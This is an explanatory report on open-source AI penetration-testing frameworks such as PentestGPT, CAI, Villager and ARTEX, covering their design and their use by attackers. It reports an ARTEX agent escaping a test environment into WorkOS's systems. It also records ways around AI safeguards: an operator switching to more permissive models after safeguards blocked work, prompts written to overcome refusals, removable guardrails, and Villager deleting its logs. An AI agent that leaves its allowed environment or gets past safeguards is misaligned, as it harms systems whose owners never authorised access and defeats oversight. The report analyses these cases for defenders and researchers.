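# Open-source AI penetration-testing frameworks and their use by attackers

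## What these frameworks are and how they work

An AI penetration-testing framework is openly released software that connects a large language model to ordinary security tools and organises the model's work on a target. The person who runs it, the operator, supplies the target and a goal, and the software works out most of the steps. Developers have published such frameworks since 2023, mainly for security teams and researchers. By late 2026, extortion gangs and state-backed groups were also running them, and government agencies had begun to write about "agentic offensive frameworks". According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that as of November 2026 it had responded to numerous incidents involving the frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

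### Penetration tests and permission

In a penetration test, skilled people try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix the weak points before an attacker finds them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages. Reconnaissance identifies the target's machines, websites and accounts. Vulnerability scanning checks these for known faults, and exploitation uses a fault to get in. Privilege escalation turns limited access into administrator rights, and lateral movement extends the break-in from the first machine to others on the same network. In the final stage, reporting, the testers tell the owner what to fix.

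All this takes expertise and time, and there are not enough people to do it. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites an estimate by the professional body ISC2 that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity experts. The paper also argues that language models suit the job because much of it is pattern matching, which is what these models do best. Company networks resemble one another, so testers spend much of the day comparing what is on the screen with faults they have met before.

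An attacker follows the same stages as a penetration tester, at least up to the report, and a scanner returns the same list of services whoever runs it. The difference is whether the system's owner has authorised the operator, which software cannot reliably check. An incident from November 2026 shows how the same program can be used in authorised testing and end up in an unauthorised intrusion, even with no criminal involved. WorkOS, which runs a platform for software developers, confirmed that an AI agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications. The agent had escaped an isolated test environment where a security researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX, the most widely reported of the frameworks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the researcher deleted the data and that WorkOS began using ARTEX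 to test its own internet-facing systems.

### The precedent of Cobalt Strike

Criminals have already adopted one legitimate penetration-testing tool, Cobalt Strike. It is a commercial product, more than a decade old, that testers use to imitate an attacker inside a client's network. Its remote control of compromised machines and its detailed reports also appealed to criminals, who have used old and unlicensed copies since at least 2016, according to Security Boulevard's *Chinese-Made Villager AI Pentest Tool Raises Cobalt Strike-Like Concerns*. In 2023 a US court allowed the product's owner, Fortra, to act against unauthorised copies together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing threat information. Two years later Fortra reported that the number of such copies in the wild had fallen by 80%. The figure is Fortra's own and measures copies rather than attacks.

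The Fortra precedent applies only partly to the new frameworks. Fortra could go to court because people were copying its product without a licence. Developers who release their code as open source give up that option, because they permit others to copy it. According to Help Net Security, other users had already made more than 12,000 forks (independent copies of the code) of ARTEX when its author closed the project in October 2026.

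The newer frameworks also differ from older tools in what the operator has to know. Cobalt Strike and similar tools follow scripted playbooks, and a person decides what to do next. The newer frameworks take a goal in plain language and make many of the decisions themselves. Dan Regalado and Amanda Rousseau of the security firm Straiker, whose report on the Villager framework is summarised in Security Boulevard, argue that this "dramatically lowers the technical barrier" to complex attacks. Straiker is a security vendor, and their claim is a forecast about people that can't be settled by reading the code.

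### The parts of a framework

The history of these frameworks, which He et al. trace through 81 papers, helps explain why they have the parts they do. In the first systems, from 2023, the model only read and wrote text. It proposed a step, and a person typed the command and pasted the output back so the model could propose another.

Developers next removed the need for a person between the model and its tools. Models could now respond with a structured request to run a particular program instead of with prose, which is known as "tool calling". The surrounding software runs the program and returns the output, and the model then decides what to do next. This cycle is called the agent loop, and a model working inside one is called an agent. Its tools are mostly programs that testers already used by hand, such as scanners, web browsers and a command line.

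Long jobs exposed the next weakness, because a model can process only so much text at once and tool output piles up quickly. PentestGPT was one of the earliest frameworks, and its developers concluded in 2023 that models already had enough knowledge to hack but lost early findings, gave too much weight to recent ones and produced false ones. Later frameworks address this by adding a shared record and a planner. The record stores findings outside the model, and each agent receives only what its task requires. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes the record in ARTEX as two linked maps, one of the target's assets and one of the goals, steps and weaknesses explored so far. The planner is an agent that reads the record and assigns small tasks to other agents but does not carry them out. Happe cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which planning on two levels improved results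 by a factor of six, while specialised agents and extra background knowledge each doubled performance.

The last part is the operator's console, usually a web page. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, ARTEX's console lets the operator watch the agents, review their findings and network traffic, and step in. How often operators step in varies widely between the cases that investigators have described.

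### One cycle on a practice machine

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are common in security training. For example, a teacher sets up a deliberately vulnerable virtual computer on a network with nothing else attached and hides a short string of characters on it. A student solves the exercise by producing the string.

The student enters the machine's address and the goal, which is to find the string. The record is still empty, so the planner's first task is to find out what the machine offers. A second agent receives that task and a list of available tools, and the model returns a request to run a scanner against the address. The framework runs the scanner, which produces a page of text. The agent extracts from it that the machine hosts a website and shares a folder of files, and both facts go into the record.

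That change makes the planner run again, now with two leads. It sends an agent to the shared folder first because checking it takes only moments. If the folder is locked, the failure goes into the record and the planner moves on to the website. If the folder opens without a password and a file inside contains the string, the planner compares the finding with the goal and stops. A reporting agent then describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, so that the teacher can restrict access to the folder.

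The hidden string gives the framework an unambiguous test of success, which a real target rarely offers. Against a real target, the model has to judge from tool output whether it has achieved anything, and it can be wrong. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point examined a campaign against cryptocurrency holdings that earned the attacker nothing. The agents in that campaign sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft.

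A competent student could do everything in the cycle by hand. Microsoft judges that ARTEX relies on existing tools and "does not introduce new attack techniques", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees that the tools offer the typical attacker no new capability. But it also says they provide "an uplift in capability", meaning that attackers achieve more with them than without them, as *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports. The NCSC's two statements are compatible if the tools let attackers do more of what they could already do. Its examples of the gain are speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low cost. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems describes a consequence in Help Net Security. Skilled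 attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else received only crude automated scans. Cheap agents make it practical to examine even a minor firm's forgotten web pages closely, so obscurity protects less than it did.

### Why the model is a separate part

The frameworks generally send text to a separate language model, which the operator chooses in the settings, and act on its reply. An FBI notice of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that ARTEX works with, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

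Model developers train their systems to refuse some requests and monitor their services for abuse, but because the framework is separate from the model, an operator blocked on one model can switch to another. Check Point's researchers saw this happen on an ARTEX installation whose contents they could read. According to IT-Online, the operator moved to more permissive Chinese models after safeguards interrupted work on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, there may be no provider able to detect abuse.

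A framework can also become more capable without any change to its own code, because a better model has come out. A claim that a framework can break into a certain kind of system is therefore incomplete without the name of the model. The research that Happe reviews is mixed on how much of the capability comes from the model and how much from the framework. In one 2025 study, recent models had enough knowledge to attack a realistic company network without reference material, though their results varied from run to run. In another study, a layer of software that simplified the tools let smaller models succeed where they had otherwise struggled, and it helped larger models too. These results suggest that both the model and the framework matter.

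### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

The tools can also be a separate part. Early developers had to connect each model to each program themselves. In 2024 Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and Happe credits it with rapid growth in the number of tools available to models.

A program that offers tools in this way is a tool server. It sends the connecting software a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, then the server runs the tool and returns the result in a form the model can read. Someone can therefore wrap a large collection of security scanners once and offer it to any assistant that follows the standard, without building a planner or agents. Villager, by contrast, is an MCP client, which uses the tools that servers offer. The word "framework"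 covers both complete systems with their own planners and collections of tools that rely on whatever model someone connects to them.

### Evaluators' scaffolds

Laboratories and government institutes write similar software to test models. It is usually called a scaffold, meaning the code around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. An evaluator runs the scaffold on CTF tasks or on a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines, and counts how often the model succeeds. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled and that the range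 was not a perfect copy of a live company network. Scaffolds differ from attackers' frameworks mostly in their purpose and surroundings, and the two can overlap, since the researcher in the WorkOS case was using ARTEX itself as a scaffold.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The academic literature grew alongside the software. He and colleagues count 2 relevant papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. The main dated releases are these:

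- **August 2023:** Deng and colleagues publish PentestGPT, in which a human operator still carries out the model's suggestions.
- **2025:** CAI appears, an open-source system in which several agents cooperate.
- **July 2025:** the Chinese company Cyberspike releases Villager.
- **26 July 2026:** a GitHub user with the name Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX.

HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, two other widely used platforms, also came out before ARTEX. ARTEX's author denied any part in the attacks and closed the project in October 2026, after the security company CrowdStrike linked it to a breach at a South Korean finance company. In November, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a "Pro" version. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft does not connect ThreatBook with the attacks. ThreatBook also discontinued the open-source edition of CyberStrikeAI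 that month, though independent forks remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

### Five kinds of evidence about misuse

Criminals could obviously use such software, given its design. There are five kinds of evidence on whether they do and what they gain, and some are much stronger than others.

Forum posts show what people in criminal circles are curious about and what they claim to have done, but such claims are easy to make up. Downloads, copies and internet scans measure how widely a tool has spread and are harder to fake, but they reveal little about intent. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the internet. A console looks much the same whether its owner is a tester or an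 attacker. Recovered records are far more revealing because they contain the operator's goals and the agents' own messages. However, they come from operators careless enough to leave a database exposed, and Check Point had ten such cases.

Incident investigations start from the victim and can establish real harm. But many investigators sell security products, and they often have to infer which software the attacker used from traces the attacker can alter. Controlled tests are the only one of the five that can measure uplift directly, by comparing results on the same targets with and without a framework. However, He and colleagues warn that CTF-style tests probably overstate what agents can do against a real organisation, because these tests present a single known target and no active defence.

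## The research frameworks PentestGPT and CAI

PentestGPT and CAI both began as research projects, and their developers published papers explaining the designs. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, co-wrote the PentestGPT paper in 2023 and is the first author of the 2025 CAI paper. CAI's documentation describes PentestGPT as the start of CAI's line of research. Between 2023 and 2025, the user's role changed from typing every command to watching the software work and interrupting when necessary.

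### What went wrong with plain chatbots

Before building *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well ordinary chatbots could carry out penetration tests. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to break into 13 practice machines, and divided the work into 182 sub-tasks to measure partial progress. Certified penetration testers typed in whatever the model proposed, even when they could see it was wrong, and reported the result without comment. This kept the testers' own skill from affecting the findings.

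The models had knowledge of the common tools and interpreted their output well. They failed most often because they lost track of the test, which happened 74 times. The versions of GPT-4 then available could process only 8,000 or 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and early findings were lost when a conversation exceeded that limit. Incorrect commands were the second most common cause, with 55 cases. The models usually picked the right tool but got its settings wrong, and occasionally they made up a tool. They also tended to pursue whatever the conversation had mentioned last, whereas experienced testers compare all the open leads before choosing one.

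Deng and colleagues doubted that a larger text limit would be enough. A single scanner can produce thousands of tokens, and the model could still favour the recent part of the conversation even when all of it fitted within the limit. If past tool output were kept in a searchable database instead, a search could easily return the wrong result because many results looked so alike.

### Three modules and a person

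PentestGPT splits the work among three separate conversations with a language model. Deng and colleagues modeled this on human teams, in which a lead tester keeps track of the whole test and gives individual tasks to junior testers who don't need to know the rest.

The Reasoning Module acts as the lead tester. It keeps a list of all findings and remaining tasks, and picks the next task from it. This addresses both the lost findings and the excessive focus on recent ones.

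The Generation Module acts as the junior tester and is meant to reduce false commands. It receives one sub-task in a fresh session and expands it into detailed steps suited to the available tools, before turning each step into a command or a description of what to click. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) notes that this separation also makes the model less likely to repeat or contradict earlier suggestions.

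Because tool output can be very long, the Parsing Module condenses scanner results, web pages, source code and the user's own instructions before they reach the other modules. The user has to specify which of these four kinds of text each input is.

The user runs the commands and gives PentestGPT the results. The user can also question the Reasoning Module about its plan. PentestGPT handles these questions in a new session with a copy of the plan, so that a casual question can't alter the original, and changes the plan only if the user explicitly asks. Deng and colleagues considered human involvement vital because they expected their checks to miss some of the model's errors.

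The PentestGPT paper also reports tests with the modules switched off one at a time. Removing the Reasoning Module reduced performance the most. Removing the Parsing Module made little difference, partly because the 32,000-token context window could hold most of the output. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping track of the test.

### The task tree

The Reasoning Module's list is called the Pentesting Task Tree. Formally, it is a pair (N, A), where N is a set of nodes arranged in a tree with a single root, and A gives each node n a set of attributes A(n). Each attribute is a name with a value, such as a status of "completed". In practice, the tree is an indented list in ordinary language that the model can read and update. The list is far shorter than the raw output it summarizes, so early findings can stay in the model's context for the whole test.

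Deng and colleagues show how the tree changes on Carrier, a practice machine from the training platform HackTheBox. In simplified form, the tree looks like this after the first scan:

- Find the open services (completed): file transfer, remote login, website
- Identify the software behind the services (to do)

Only one task is open, so the Reasoning Module passes it to the Generation Module. The person runs the resulting command and reports what came back, and the tree becomes:

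- Find the open services (completed): file transfer, remote login, website
- Identify the software behind the services (completed)
  - Look for weaknesses in the website (to do)
  - Check the remote-login service for known faults (to do)

One result has closed a task and opened two more. PentestGPT then checks that the model changed only the tree's leaves, the nodes with nothing beneath them. A single test result should not alter the rest of the tree, so a change higher up suggests that the model made something up. If PentestGPT finds such a change, it sends the tree back for correction. The Reasoning Module then compares the two open tasks and chooses the website, because websites are often the weaker point. The remote-login task stays on the list in case the website offers no way in.

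The tree also helps with weaknesses that matter only in combination. On a second practice machine, a file-transfer service and a website exposed the same files, and a tester needed both to get in. GPT-4 by itself found the weakness in the file service but never connected it with the website. PentestGPT moved between the two services and found that the files were identical. It still tended to make suggestions that a human expert would avoid, such as guessing passwords before properly scanning for weaknesses.

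### How PentestGPT lost its human operator

The 2023 paper already described PentestGPT as one component of a planned, fully automated system for users without deep security knowledge. PentestGPT's website now presents version 1.0 as the change from an interactive assistant to an autonomous agent, with "minimal human intervention" between the first scan and the captured string.

The current release instead runs on Claude Code or Codex, general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that can already execute programs and read the results. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes a default mode for capture-the-flag tasks with three stages: reconnaissance, exploitation and a written walkthrough. In penetration-test mode, the stages are asset discovery, vulnerability identification and a report. Each stage passes its findings to the next without human involvement. According to PentestGPT's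 main documentation, operators can also save a session and resume it later.

There is some support for relying on a general coding agent instead of a carefully divided design. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two coding agents with simple prompts outscored most of the 13 specialised open-source frameworks they tested. They also identified memory management as a key factor in performance, so the problem that led to the task tree remains with newer models.

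According to its documentation, PentestGPT's maintained autonomous component works somewhat differently from the fixed stages. A model called the Supervisor reads the current state of the test from a small database and returns one decision in a set format. The software checks the format and reserves a single task for a second model, the Executor. When the Executor finishes, the software checks its log and the evidence attached to its result before recording the attempt and any findings. The cycle repeats until the test is finished. If the program stops halfway, it can pick up the reserved task again.

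This loop replaced an earlier autonomous version that had an instructor, an executor and a judge, according to a change note in PentestGPT's *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*. The main change in memory is that ordinary software now controls the record, whereas in the 2023 design a model rewrote the tree and a check followed. Demanding evidence is a sensible precaution because 8 of the 13 frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested falsely reported finding a hidden string at least once.

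The interactive version is still available as pentestgpt-legacy, with its three sessions and task tree. It supports more model providers than the autonomous version and can use models that run on the operator's own computer. Forks have also spread the autonomous version beyond the original project. One fork includes the version 1.0 description and a warning that the software is only a research prototype.

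### How CAI divides the work

CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, lets the model run tools from the start. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe its six parts in *CAI*: agents, tools, handoffs, patterns, turns and human-in-the-loop.

Each agent is a language model with a security role and tools for running commands, searching the web, working with code and setting up secure connections. In a handoff, one agent passes the work to another with a different speciality. A pattern defines which agents take part and how they cooperate. The paper illustrates three patterns, one each for a "red team" agent for attack exercises, a "blue team" agent for defence, and a bug bounty agent, which looks for web application faults that companies pay outsiders to report. The three agents have similar tools but different objectives.

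CAI works in turns, each of which runs the agent loop until the agent decides there is nothing more to do or a person steps in. A tracing component logs the agents' actions and handoffs. The framework supports more than 300 models, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)* (2025).

In the paper's main demonstration, a user asks CAI to search a network for robots with a web page, and CAI finds an industrial robot that still has its factory password. It identifies the robot's software and looks up the known faults. It then does forensic work, reading the robot's logs, which indicate that someone had disabled the zones in which the robot stops to protect people nearby. CAI used the same tools throughout, though a tester, an intruder and an incident investigator would each want a different part of the session.

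Deng and colleagues could match each PentestGPT module to a failure they had counted. The CAI paper contains less analysis of why models fail. CAI's tools let a model do more than produce text, and its specialised agents give each model a narrower job. The human-in-the-loop component has the clearest link to a weakness it addresses. In the team's own trials, CAI did well on short, self-contained exercises but fell behind the best humans on most machines that required a long chain of dependent steps. Timely human help improved the results, especially in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions).

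A person can interrupt CAI at any point with a keystroke, give it guidance and let it continue. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this a cornerstone of the design and write that fully autonomous security systems "remain premature". The supervision they describe is fairly relaxed, though. During one week-long trial, a single researcher watched several copies of CAI at once in separate windows.

None of the six parts is a shared memory like PentestGPT's tree. In that trial, the team started each copy without knowledge of the others so that facts about one exercise could not contaminate the next.

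The six parts don't include guardrails either, a term that in AI software usually means checks on a model's input or output. Alias Robotics' product page, *CAI*, lists "guardrails protection" as a feature of the free edition. Since the code is public, a capable user could remove such checks.

### Levels of autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also proposed a four-level scale of autonomy for security tools. A tool's level depends on how many of four activities it can perform by itself: planning, scanning, exploiting a fault, and mitigation (applying a countermeasure).

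| Level | Name | What the software does by itself | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | None of the four | Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Planning | PentestGPT (the 2023 design) |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Planning, scanning and exploitation | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | All four | CAI |

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) extended the scale to six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Level 0 means working without tools, and level 5 means full autonomy in all conditions. *CAI Fluency* (2025) treats level 5 as an aspiration. It also distinguishes automation, in which a system carries out predefined tasks, from autonomy, which requires it to adapt. A level 3 system resembles a car that can drive itself on a motorway but needs a driver ready to take over when something unexpected happens. *Cybersecurity AI* says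 that CAI "aims for" level 4, with a human overseeing its choices.

That wording is more careful than the table in the first paper, which lists CAI as fully automating all four activities. The scale comes from CAI's developers and measures the range of a system's abilities more than its independence from people. By the table's criteria, the current PentestGPT would reach only level 3, because it writes a report and leaves the repairs to others. But it runs from start to finish without anyone, while CAI's developers insist on a supervisor, so for someone worried about misuse, PentestGPT may be the more autonomous system.

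The two PentestGPT designs and CAI compare as follows:

| | PentestGPT, 2023 | PentestGPT, current autonomous version | CAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who plans** | The Reasoning Module, subject to the user's corrections | The coding agent within set stages, or the Supervisor | The agents, within a chosen pattern |
| **Who runs the tools** | A person | The agent | The agents |
| **What it remembers** | The task tree | Findings from earlier stages, saved sessions and a database | The context of one running copy, plus a log of actions |
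| **Where a person can intervene** | At every step | Mainly in setting the target, goal and mode | At any moment, by interrupting |

### The case for releasing CAI openly

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give two reasons for publishing CAI's code, the first of which is to widen access. They argue that advanced security tools should not belong only to rich companies and governments, and they object to a bug bounty market in which a few large platforms handle most of the reports and small firms are mostly left out. They open their paper with examples of states using AI for hostile purposes, including a North Korean research centre, and present wider access as a way for everyone else to keep up.

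The argument depends on defenders gaining at least as much as attackers, which the paper's experiments do not test. In a one-week trial, people without a security background reported six faults with CAI's help and professionals reported four, but neither group was compared with people working without CAI. Even if the tool did account for the novices' success, it could also help novice attackers.

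The second reason is transparency. The team believes that AI companies understate what their models can do in an attack because they test them without proper tools and agents. An open framework lets outsiders run the test themselves. The team's main example is OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had said that the model did not advance real-world exploitation enough to count as a medium risk, while CAI solved 14 of 23 selected exercises with it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see a direct contradiction, but I don't think the evidence shows one, because a model can solve practice exercises and still offer little help against a defended organisation. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that tests without tools are a poor measure of what a model can do with them. Public code makes the difference easy to check.

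Alias Robotics has a commercial interest too, as it sells a paid edition of CAI alongside the free one.

### Licences and what enforces them

PentestGPT uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A disclaimer in the documentation limits the tool to educational purposes and authorised testing. The licence contains no such limit, so the disclaimer is mainly a statement of what the developers condone.

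CAI's terms are narrower and less clear. The 2025 paper describes an MIT licence "for research purposes". According to Alias Robotics' documentation, research use is free but professional or commercial users must obtain a licence. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects, listed the licence as "other" in September 2025. The project's disclaimer, reproduced in Trendshift's *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, prohibits illegal use and includes a request not to use the code for cybercrime. Anyone who downloads the software accepts these terms. In theory, this gives Alias Robotics some of the legal leverage that Fortra used against unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike. But criminals who already risk prosecution for breaking into computers are unlikely to worry about a software licence.

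Technical enforcement is weak in both cases. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their measures against misuse included monitoring how people used PentestGPT, and they cited Langfuse, a service that records the activity of AI applications. The current version still sends data to Langfuse, though the documentation now describes the purpose as improving the tool. The data include the type of target, the length of the session and which tools ran, but not the commands' output or any credentials. Leaving those out protects a legitimate client's secrets, but the developers would struggle to tell a break-in from a test without them. Users can switch the reporting off with one setting.

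The documentation also tells operators to run the autonomous version in an isolated, disposable environment that contains only authorised targets. This is good advice, as the ARTEX agent showed when it got out of a test environment and into WorkOS's systems, but it relies on operators to follow it.

The model provider may be the more effective check. The autonomous PentestGPT needs an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, and either company can refuse a request or close the account. In 2023, PentestGPT's developers, Deng and colleagues, acknowledged using prompts designed to overcome refusals. CAI and the interactive PentestGPT can both work with models on the operator's own machine, where no provider monitors the requests. Alias Robotics has announced an "Unrestricted Mode" for its own security model, intended for professionals whose legitimate work triggers refusals.

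## The tool platforms HexStrike AI, Villager, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX

The PentestGPT and CAI papers explain the reasons for their software's design. Much less information is available about HexStrike AI, Villager, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. The main sources are project descriptions aimed at prospective users, a few remarks to journalists, and analyses by security companies that examined the software or found it running on servers. The four platforms leave different amounts of work to the operator. HexStrike AI mainly gives tools to a model that the operator already uses, while ARTEX can generate its own objectives from a list of targets.

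### HexStrike AI

Mohammad Osama published HexStrike AI on GitHub in 2025. iTnews interviewed him when the software was new and reported in *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* that he wanted AI to give defenders and authorised testers the same speed it was starting to give attackers.

HexStrike AI is a tool server that the operator runs, by default on their own computer, and connects to an assistant that supports the Model Context Protocol. Osama's examples of such assistants include Claude, GPT and Microsoft Copilot. According to the developer's description on Ecosyste.ms, version 6.0 has more than 150 security tools and more than 12 autonomous agents. Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools, offers HexStrike AI as a package.

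HexStrike AI works in five steps, according to a copy of its documentation on the website of TypingMind, a chat application. A model connects to the server, and a "decision engine" analyses the target and chooses how to test it. Agents then carry out the tests, the system adapts to what they find, and the operator gets a visual report of weaknesses and risks.

Sceptics could argue that HexStrike AI is mainly a wrapper, a layer that turns a model's requests into commands for existing programs, rather than a real decision engine. If an operator asks Claude to check a practice website for known faults through a wrapper, Claude reads the descriptions of the available scanners, picks one and interprets the output. With a decision engine, Claude could send the address and let the server choose the scanner and its settings. A wrapper's results would depend almost entirely on the model, whereas a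 good engine might partly make up for a weak one.

Osama rejects the description of HexStrike AI as a wrapper. He told iTnews that it "analyses targets and adapts strategy automatically" and uses MCP only to communicate. He said it also compares findings across tools, works out which faults an attacker could combine, and learns from the results. He accepted a comparison with Metasploit but called Metasploit a static collection.

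These claims have little independent support. HexStrike AI's documentation and startup message both mention the decision engine, but the developer wrote both. Joshua Berkowitz looked at the code for his personal blog and found working connections to several common scanners, which confirms the tool server, but his description of the engine follows the project's own architecture overview. iTnews connected a copy to Claude and used it to collect information about websites, which a wrapper could do just as well, and noted that nobody had yet tested the software independently.

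"Decision engine" could mean either a second language model that reasons about each target or a fixed table that matches types of target to suitable scanners. Both would choose tools automatically, but the table couldn't adapt to a situation its author hadn't thought of.

The figure of 150 tools may also be too high. PolicyLayer's *Hexstrike Ai MCP server*, an entry in a registry of tool servers, lists exactly 150 functions that a model can call, including housekeeping functions such as clearing a cache and deleting a file. If Osama is counting the same functions, there are fewer than 150 separate security tools. PolicyLayer rates both of those housekeeping functions as critical risks, and a model could do damage by deleting the wrong file.

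On this evidence, HexStrike AI looks like a large wrapper that may have some useful logic of its own. A wrapper can still help. In the PentestGPT team's tests, chatbots usually picked the right tool but got its settings wrong, and a server that takes a few named inputs leaves less room for that mistake. A similar layer helped smaller models in one study that Happe reviewed.

The operator still has to connect a model, name the target and decide whether the results are believable. If the model is a commercial assistant, its provider also receives the requests and can refuse them. Despite these limits, people on criminal forums claimed soon after the release that they had used HexStrike AI against Citrix products.

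### Villager

Villager is an MCP client, so it plans the work itself and calls tools that servers provide. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) dates the tool's release to 23 July 2025, when Cyberspike published it on the Python Package Index, the public repository for Python software. Villager's author goes by stupidfish001 and formerly competed in capture-the-flag contests for a Chinese team called HSCSEC.

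An operator gives Villager a task in ordinary language, with a short summary, a fuller description and a statement of what would show that the task is done, such as a list of exploitable faults. Villager breaks the task into subtasks and tracks which depend on others. It runs independent subtasks at the same time, while the rest wait for the results they need. When a subtask fails, the model makes a new plan.

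A software library enforces a set format for the model's answers so that the next step can read them. This prevents a rambling answer from stopping the whole chain, but the library doesn't check whether a correctly formatted finding is true.

Villager uses DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for planning. It connects to the model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, which many other providers also support, so an operator could probably switch models without much work. Regalado and Rousseau also found a test script that refers to a custom model on Cyberspike's server.

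Villager supplements the model's knowledge with a library of 4,201 prompts. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches stored text for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. According to Regalado and Rousseau, the library helps the model write exploits and make decisions during a test. They describe it in one place as a set of system prompts and in another as a vulnerability database, and they don't measure its effect. The effect could be considerable, since background knowledge helped in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, but the number of prompts doesn't indicate their quality.

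Villager can control a web browser, run code directly or open a Kali Linux container, an isolated environment that software can quickly create and delete. It creates a container when it needs a scanner or similar program, then destroys the container and its activity logs after 24 hours. Regalado and Rousseau call this "forensic evasion", and The Hacker News (2025) repeats this interpretation.

The containers alone would prove little, because developers often use disposable containers, and a fresh one keeps leftovers from one job out of the next. Deleting the logs is harder to explain, because a tester working for a client needs a record of what the software did to support the report and to answer questions if something breaks. Automatic deletion makes more sense for someone who doesn't want that record, although it might also be the result of careless design. It removes evidence only from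 the operator's side, so the target's own logs survive.

Regalado and Rousseau call Villager's task system "command and control". Security specialists normally use that term for software that sends orders to compromised machines, such as Cobalt Strike, but Villager sends its orders first to its own agents and tools. The operator can track progress through an overview of active tasks, a diagram of how the tasks relate, and detailed but temporary logs.

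### Cyberspike's earlier product

Straiker's findings about Villager's maker, Cyberspike, are more troubling than the tool's basic design. Someone registered Cyberspike's web domain in November 2023 under the name of Changchun Anshanyuan Technology, a Chinese company listed as a developer of AI and other software. Regalado and Rousseau found no working company website or any of the usual traces of a business, but archived pages from 2023 show a product, also called Cyberspike, that visitors could buy or download as a trial.

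The researchers found a copy of its installer on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. The installer contained a remote-access tool with plug-ins for viewing a victim's screen, recording keystrokes, turning on the webcam and taking over Discord accounts. Regalado and Rousseau compared three representative components with AsyncRAT, a remote-access trojan that has been on GitHub since 2019 and is popular with attackers, and found that the files were identical. Another plug-in was Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting Windows passwords. Cyberspike had apparently been selling other people's hacking tools as a package under its own name.

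The earlier product is a good reason to distrust Cyberspike. Some authorised exercises involve remote control of machines, because the client wants to know how far a real intruder would get, but it is hard to see why a company would pay a tester to take over its employees' Discord accounts. This matters to anyone who installs Villager, because the software fetches its Kali container from Cyberspike's server.

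Regalado and Rousseau's report is weaker evidence about Villager itself. They match AsyncRAT to the 2023 product but do not report finding it in the 2025 framework. They also conclude that Villager's discovery "in active use on VirusTotal" confirms that attackers have deployed such tools. But anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, including a researcher or a worried administrator, so an upload shows only that somebody had a copy. The report's attack scenarios illustrate what the design allows and include no success rates.

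### CyberStrikeAI

A developer with the GitHub name Ed1s0nZ added the first code for CyberStrikeAI on 8 November 2025, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for signs of attacks, took an interest in the tool after Amazon shared the address of a server involved in attacks on Fortinet firewalls. The server was running CyberStrikeAI.

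According to its description, the project is a program written in Go that combines more than 100 security tools with an "intelligent orchestration engine", predefined roles and a system of skills. In agent software, a role generally defines what kind of specialist the model acts as, and a skill is a set of instructions that the model loads for a particular type of job. A tester assigned to a website and one assigned to a company's internal network could then use the same model and most of the same tools but follow different instructions. CAI's specialised agents serve a similar purpose.

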